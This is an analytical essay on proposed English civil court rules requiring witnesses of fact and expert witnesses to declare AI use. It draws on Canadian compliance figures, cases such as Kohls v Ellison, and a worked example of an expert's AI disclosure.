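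Almost nobody complied with the Canadian Federal Court's requirement to declare AI use. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*, reported that the court had received two declarations in about ten months, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. According to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, the chief justice, Paul Crampton, put the total for 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, or at most about one in 7,000. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) recorded a running total of four or five by May 2025.

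Crampton saw three possible explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first can hardly account for the whole gap. In an interview for *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), Crampton said that more than half the room raised their hands when speakers at legal conferences asked who used AI. But the question covered every use of AI, including many that the court does not want declared. The number of missing declarations is therefore unknown, though it must be far larger than the number received.

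Some lawyers may also have misunderstood the rule. In November 2024 the court posted videos in which two judges explained it. According to Schmitz's description of the English-language video, Justice Alan Diner said that lawyers did not have to declare grammar checkers or legal research software, but did have to declare asking generative AI for the leading cases, even if they then checked every case. He suggested asking whether AI was doing work that the lawyer would once have done personally or given to a junior. The test is sensible, but the video ran for more than 14 minutes, and a lawyer who needed that much explanation might well have got it wrong. English witnesses would have to interpret "influenced" with less legal knowledge than those lawyers had.

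People may also have stayed silent because they feared the consequences. The court had tried to allay this fear by promising that a declaration would not in itself count against anyone, but the promise made little difference to the number of declarations. English witnesses have no such promise, and some will have heard that the two people in *Godwin* met with suspicion after mentioning a digital assistant.

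The court then warned, in practice guidelines of June 2025, that breaching the notice could lead to a costs order, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. That month an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose that he had used generative AI in a written argument. His use of AI was discovered through two invented case citations. Crampton told Schmitz that the court would not hesitate to increase such awards or to ask lawyers why it should not hold them in contempt.

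The penalty depended on false citations, which anyone could check. If the lawyer had removed them, the court would probably never have known about the use of AI. An altered memory is seldom so easy to detect. A false "he apologised" in a tenant's statement, for example, reads like the rest of the statement.

Low compliance has not deterred other Canadian courts and tribunals. By July 2026, 19 of them required parties to disclose their use of AI, according to Law360 Canada. This shows that disclosure requirements are popular with courts and tribunals, but not that they work.

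### Silence and a signed denial

The Canadian figures are a serious warning for the Council's proposal, but the two rules work differently. In Canada, only people who have used AI must add a declaration, so a document without one may come from someone who did not use AI, forgot to declare it or chose to hide it. The Council wants every witness of fact to make the declaration, so a missing one would be obvious, and a witness with something to hide would have to sign a false one. Many people who would leave out a declaration might hesitate to do that.

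Crampton wanted the Canadian paragraph to make the other side look harder at the citations and evidence. But a witness who denies that AI influenced their statement gives the other side a reason to check it less carefully, so a false denial may do more harm than saying nothing.

New South Wales is the closer comparison, because witnesses there have had to state since February 2025 that they did not use generative AI. The English rule committee would learn very little about how many witnesses obey the rule by counting these declarations, since honest and dishonest witnesses file the same sentence. To learn whether the rule changes behaviour, researchers would have to find out how witnesses prepared their statements before and after it began, or how many denials later proved false. Reported cases would give only a minimum number of false denials, because they can include only those that somebody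 discovered.

### The cost of arguing about AI

The barrister at Doughty Street worries less about the principle behind a declaration than about enforcing it, and in particular about satellite litigation, meaning side disputes that grow separately from the main claim. For example, in a case about a boiler, the landlord's solicitor might think the tenant's statement too fluent, run it through an AI detector, and ask for the drafts and chatbot conversations. The tenant's solicitor might reply that they are privileged. If the landlord then applied to strike out the statement, both sides would have to pay for a hearing about how it was written.

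The vague word "influenced" would make such applications easier to bring. The richer party would benefit most, because it could better afford to argue them. Privacy is also at risk, as Reed Smith warns that the court may order intrusive disclosure if a witness hides or misuses AI.

Supporters of a declaration can reply that it would have most of its effect without any dispute. It might deter some witnesses, make others aware of the rule and give the opposing barrister a question to ask.

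Deterrence is the least certain of these benefits. A witness willing to lie about a car accident will probably also lie about using ChatGPT, and is unlikely to be caught. The declaration may have more effect on an honest witness with a lot to lose, because if that witness signs it and then admits in the witness box that a chatbot rewrote part of the statement, the judge may doubt the rest.

The educational benefit is more plausible. Many people don't know that "own words" could rule out a chatbot, and a sentence they must sign is harder to miss than a notice on a court's website. But a witness who first sees the declaration when the statement is finished may already have spent weeks revising it with AI, and must then either sign anyway or start again from a memory that may have changed. The committee could require witnesses to read the AI declaration before a lawyer takes their evidence,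 as they already do with the PD 57AC confirmation, although a litigant in person would have to find it alone.

Cross-examiners can already ask witnesses about AI without a declaration. Ashurst, a law firm, suggests targeted questions about whether and how a witness used it if a party suspects that a statement is not in the witness's own words. A declaration would make the answer more important. At present, a witness who admits to using ChatGPT may have broken the "own words" rule, which many people have never read. With a declaration, the admission could also contradict something the witness had signed. That is useful if the AI changed an important fact, but a barrister could also use it to embarrass a witness who had only used AI to correct punctuation.

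The risk of side disputes is a good reason to limit the consequences of a declaration. It is a weaker reason for having no declaration, since arguments about AI arise without one, as *Godwin* and *FGD* show. The committee could require a party to identify a specific passage and explain why it matters before seeking an order about AI. It could also say that a detector's score is not enough on its own. In most cases the judge could then deal with the point at trial by hearing the witness and deciding how much weight to give the statement.

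### Drafts and interview records

An honest witness needs a way to prove that a declaration is true, and the simplest is to keep the first draft and the chatbot's version. A copy of the conversation is better because it also shows what the witness asked for. A judge would view "correct the spelling" very differently from "make this more convincing", even if the two requests produced similar paragraphs.

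Jason Godwin said that he had written his first draft in Word. If he still had the file, comparing it with the final version could have confirmed or disproved his account. Klein did not say whether anybody had asked for the drafts, and people without lawyers might not think to keep them. It would take almost no effort to add a line of guidance beside the declaration telling witnesses to save what they wrote before using AI.

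Privilege usually prevents an opponent from demanding drafts as evidence, although the party can choose to reveal them. Drafts are therefore more useful for defending an honest witness than for catching a dishonest one, who will keep them private. Even an honest party may hesitate to reveal one draft, because the opponent can then argue that fairness requires disclosing the others.

A first draft also has limited value if the witness used AI before it was written, because it may already contain a detail picked up from a chatbot. A dated record of what the witness said soon after the events is better evidence, as the police interview was in *FGD*. Few civil witnesses have anything like that, but some sent a text message or an email, or made a complaint, at the time.

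The next best evidence is the solicitor's record of the first interview. PD 57AC requires one, and the committee could extend that duty to other civil trials when a lawyer uses AI to prepare the statement. An audio recording would let the solicitor check whether the draft keeps every "I think" before the witness signs. The solicitor should record openly. Klein admitted the transcripts of William's secret recordings into evidence in *Godwin*, but he saw a real danger that William had infringed the privacy of the people he recorded.

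## Why experts would disclose AI use and not deny it

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council accepted that an expert's evidence "may properly include AI generated material" if the expert identifies and explains it. Experts would therefore say how AI had shaped their evidence, whereas witnesses of fact would declare that it had not. AI can contribute to expert work without spoiling it because another expert can check the material behind it. For example, an engineer who gives evidence about a collapsed wall usually has better records than a tenant who remembers a landlord's promise, and the other side's engineer can go through the photographs, measurements and calculations.

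Experts would disclose AI use because their opinions normally draw on other people's work, such as published research, a laboratory's tests or an assistant's measurements. A tenant's account, by contrast, is useful because it comes from the tenant's own memory. Practice Direction 35, which supplements the rules on experts, already requires the report to list the material the expert relied on, and to say who carried out any test or measurement and whether the expert supervised it. If a program measured the cracks in the wall from photographs, the judge needs to know how accurate it was, and a ban would only deprive the court of the measurements.

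The opinion must still be the expert's. Under paragraph 3.3 of the practice direction, experts sign a statement of truth confirming that the report contains their "true and complete professional opinions". An engineer who asked a chatbot why a wall fell and pasted in its answer without forming a view could not honestly sign that statement, even if the report fully disclosed the chatbot's use.

The Council was also concerned about fairness between experts. Suppose one engineer reads 300 pages of site records and the other uses AI to search 30,000. If the second engineer does not mention the AI, the first cannot ask what it was set to search for, and the judge may think the second was simply more thorough.

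### What changed between February and October

In February, the working group proposed amending paragraph 3.3 so that experts would explain any use of AI beyond administrative uses such as transcription, and name the tools. This went further than the group's own reasoning, since it found it "difficult to see" why an expert should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to extract material from a large set of documents. Neither use is administrative, so the expert would have had to disclose both.

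The October recommendation is narrower. Local Government Lawyer reported that the declaration would apply where AI had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the report. According to Legal Futures, it would have to be detailed enough for the court and the other parties to scrutinise and test the evidence. The Expert Witness Institute adds that the Council's 2014 guidance on instructing experts would gain good practice guidelines on AI.

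| | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert discloses | Any AI use beyond administrative uses | AI that generated or influenced the substance of the report |
| How much detail | An explanation of the use | Enough to let others test the evidence |
| Naming the tool | Always | Only exceptionally |
| Where the requirement would appear | The expert's statement of truth | An amendment to the Civil Procedure Rules, with guidelines in the 2014 guidance |

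The entry on naming the tool comes from Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair. According to So, she expected that the declaration might cover the expert's method, confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, "exceptionally although not always", identify the tool. The final report separately rejects a general duty to name tools, but that decision concerns lawyers.

The AI tool's name matters more for some tasks than for others. If AI summarised a contract, the other side can check the summary against the contract and has little use for the name. If a program estimated the width of a crack, the opposing expert may need its name and version to find out how often it is wrong. The requirement to give enough detail to test the evidence could therefore oblige an expert to name the tool in such a case, even without a general rule that tools must be named.

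Legal Futures called the experts' declaration "similar" to the one for witnesses of fact. Both use the phrase "generated or influenced", but the vagueness of "influenced" does less harm in an expert report. A tenant who is unsure whether a chatbot influenced their statement may be unable to sign, while an engineer with the same doubt can describe what happened and leave the judge to decide whether it matters.

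The October version may have lost a useful assurance, however. The February consultation question described a confirmation, in the statement of truth, that the report identified and explained any AI the expert had used. Every expert would have signed it, so a report that mentioned no AI would have been a signed assurance that there was none to explain. If only experts with something to disclose must make the October declaration, as Local Government Lawyer's account suggests, a report that does not mention AI would be as hard to interpret as a filing without a declaration in Canada's Federal Court. The rule committee could avoid this by combining the February confirmation with the October test.

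### How many experts use AI

The Council's evidence of need came mainly from the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses. The survey ran online from 1 to 22 September 2025, and 525 experts took part, according to RICS, the surveyors' professional body. A fifth of them (about 105) had used AI as expert witnesses. The figure a year earlier was 9.31%, according to *AI*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. The Law Society Gazette reported that 89% wanted specific guidance on experts' use of AI.

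Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*, estimates that 31,000 people do this work, about 7,500 of them regularly. The survey reached fewer than 2% of the 31,000, and those who chose to answer may differ from the rest. But the share using AI had doubled in a year, and the survey is now more than a year old, so current use is probably higher.

The 20% figure also does not measure how much AI affected anyone's evidence. One respondent used ChatGPT Plus as "a debating board" to challenge their opinions and prompt ideas, but not to create content. The February proposal would have covered this use, since debating an opinion is not administrative. Under the October test, whether it was covered would depend on what came of the debate. For example, if a chatbot suggested frost damage and an engineer then investigated frost, AI arguably influenced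 the report, and the engineer could disclose that in one sentence.

Pressure from the lawyers who instruct experts is a more serious problem. At an earlier Bond Solon conference, Mr Justice Waksman responded to the survey's findings by condemning a solicitor who had insisted on using an AI-generated expert report. He called this a "gross breach of duty", according to Solicitor News' *High Court warns experts after solicitor insisted on using AI drafted report*. A duty to disclose only the expert's own use of AI would not cover this, because an expert who signed the solicitor's draft could truthfully say they had not used AI. The declaration should cover AI used by anyone who contributed to the report.

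In a survey by the consultancy Secretariat (2026) and ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, 17% of law firms were using AI with expert witnesses and 45% were evaluating it.

### The invented articles in *Kohls v Ellison*

The interim report gave one example of an expert whose use of AI went wrong. *Kohls v Ellison* was a federal court challenge to a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. To defend the law, the state's attorney general filed a written declaration from a Stanford professor about the dangers of AI and misinformation. The professor had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and it cited academic articles that did not exist.

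The challengers' lawyers discovered the problem when they could not find one of the cited articles. The professor then checked his declaration and admitted that it contained two invented citations and a third with an error in its author list. He explained that he had left notes in his draft reminding himself to add references, and that GPT-4o had apparently treated them as instructions to supply some. He stood by his opinions and offered a corrected version.

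In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to accept the correction and excluded his evidence. In a passage quoted by Kennedys, she criticised him for falling for "the siren call of relying too heavily on AI", though she did not object to his using AI for research. She also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI and how they checked the results. The High Court later referred to the case in *Ayinde*, its own judgment on invented authorities.

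Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, warns experts not to assume that knowing their subject lets them spot AI's errors "by eye". The professor knew the subject well enough to testify about it but still missed the invented articles.

The Council cited *Kohls* to show that undisclosed AI use can put false evidence before a court. The case supports a duty to verify more directly than a duty to disclose, since the other side found the false citations without being told about AI, and disclosure would not have corrected them. But a duty to disclose might have helped earlier, because having to write down which passages he had used GPT-4o for and how he had checked them would have given the professor a reason to look up the references.

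An English family case is closer to what the October test covers. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and a later addendum. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and could not give the evidence considerable weight. A parenting assessment depends on the assessor's judgment of people they have met, so the judge needs to know whose judgment it contains, and a library search can't establish that.

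### Joanna Smith's advice to experts

Smith spoke at Bond Solon's conference in Westminster in early November 2026, about a week after the final report appeared. She urged experts to disclose AI use to solicitors and the court without waiting for a rule. She warned that experts who did not properly indicate AI use that might "directly or even indirectly" affect their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination.

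Smith is a senior judge who helped to write the recommendation, but a speech cannot create a procedural duty. Some of what Smith asked for is probably compulsory already, however. Experts must already say who carried out any measurement they rely on, which would be hard to do without mentioning the software if software took it. Smith thought that experts' duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence had not changed.

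She saw the main danger as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". She advised experts to find out, when they receive instructions, whether they may use AI at all, since data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules might prevent it. Even if the instructions do not mention AI, she said, experts should tell the solicitor how they intend to use it. Raising the matter early leaves time to change plans. An engineer who has already uploaded a client's site records cannot take them back by disclosing the upload in the finished report.

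### Expert bodies and the likely objections

The Civil Justice Council lists no representative of an expert witness body among the working group's members. EWI had already said that it would encourage judges to consider guidance on AI for experts, and that it was developing its own. When the consultation opened, EWI invited members to send their views by 5 April 2026. It asked whether guidance for experts should come from their professional bodies and, if so, what experts should do when the bodies they belong to disagree. A surveyor who belongs to two such bodies, for example, could face this problem. The October plan to put guidelines in the Council's guidance would give all civil experts a common text.

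The Academy of Experts issued its *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in January 2026, before the Council consulted. It tells experts that they remain responsible for work done with AI and that AI cannot replace their opinion. It also says they should be slow to conclude that software is not AI, and should investigate if in doubt. Tanna and Bridge explain in *AI in the witness box* that the guidance sorts uses of AI by risk. A checklist in Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* reminds experts to find out whether anyone on their team has used AI and to consider disclosing it. The October recommendation would make disclosure a duty.

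Experts could object that the duty would take too much time. An engineer may consult AI dozens of times over several months, and a full account might take longer to write than some sections of the report. Disclosure can extend to the prompts themselves. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a recent ruling by an American district judge that the prompts an expert's team used to select documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of them.

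The October test limits the burden because experts can leave out uses that did not affect the substance. Some burden remains because an expert cannot always tell at the time which uses will matter. Saving prompts and results as the work proceeds is much less work than reconstructing them afterwards, and engineers already keep their calculations for the same reason. The report could summarise the method, and the expert could provide the full record if the other side gives a reason to see it.

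Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A prompt may repeat a client's trade secrets or something the solicitor said about the case. Part 35 has a workable compromise for the expert's instructions, which are not privileged. The expert summarises them in the report, and the court will not order disclosure of a particular document unless there are reasonable grounds to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete. The rule committee could treat prompts the same way. But if an expert has put confidential papers into a public chatbot, the harm comes from the upload, so keeping quiet about it protects only the expert.

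Experts may also fear that disclosing AI use will make it easy for the opposing barrister to attack them. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an American expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. An English expert who reads about such a case might prefer not to disclose their own use of AI.

Smith's warning suggests that silence is riskier than disclosure, because an expert who hides AI use may have to explain both the use and the omission. Barristers do not necessarily regard AI use as disqualifying. RICS reported that James McCreath, who cross-examines experts, told the 2025 Bond Solon conference that experts should feel free to use AI for a first draft of complex factual material, as long as they checked the detail. A barrister with a weak case may still exaggerate the importance of a trivial use. The new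 guidelines could repeat the Canadian Federal Court's promise that a disclosure does not in itself count against anyone, which would give a judge a reason to cut short pointless questions.

### A disclosure the other side could test

The example disclosure below is more useful than "AI assisted in the preparation of this report", which would be true of thousands of reports and would not help anyone examine them. The engineer, the wall and the software are invented, and the wording has no official status.

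> I used AI for two parts of my work. My assistant used a search tool to look through 4,200 pages of site records for references to drainage behind the wall. It returned 61 pages, and I read them all. My assistant then read 200 of the rejected pages, chosen at random, and found one more reference, which I have taken into account. I also used a program, CrackGauge 3.1, to measure the main crack in photographs taken before the collapse. It gave a width of 9 mm on 3 March and 14 mm on 21 April. I measured 20 of the photographs by hand, and 18 of my results were within 1 mm of the program's. I did not use AI to reach my opinion that blocked drains caused the collapse. I have kept the search instructions, the list of pages and the program's results.

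The other side's engineer could begin with the search. One missed page in a sample of 200 suggests about 21 among the 4,139 rejected pages. An estimate based on one page is weak, and the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 100. But 21 is high enough to justify asking for a larger sample, especially if the pages found so far give different dates for when the drains were last cleared.

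The search instructions may reveal a bigger weakness, which is that the assistant looked only for drainage. If the opponent believes that a neighbour's trench undermined the wall, they can see from the instructions that nobody searched for the trench. Even if every page the engineer read was genuine and every summary accurate, the selection would still favour one explanation. Without the disclosure, the opponent might have assumed that the engineer had considered the whole file.

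The engineer relies on 5 mm of crack growth in seven weeks, but the program and the hand measurements disagreed by more than 1 mm in two of the 20 photographs. The opponent would want to know how large those differences were and whether they affected the photographs from 3 March and 21 April. A 4 mm error in either of those could account for most of the apparent growth. The disclosure names the program and its version, so the opponent's engineer can run the same photographs through it, and can also measure them by hand.

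Much of this could happen before trial. Part 35 lets a party send the other side's expert written questions to clarify the report, and the court can direct the experts to meet and list the points they disagree on. If the two engineers agreed that the crack had grown by at least 3 mm, the judge might not need to hear about CrackGauge.

The sentence denying that AI helped to form the opinion is the hardest to test, and it has the same weakness as a tenant's declaration about a witness statement. If the engineer had asked a chatbot for the cause and deleted the conversation, the report might look no different. But the opponent can ask the engineer why blocked drains fit the evidence better than a trench, and what would change their opinion. An engineer who had adopted the chatbot's answer would have to defend reasoning they had not done.
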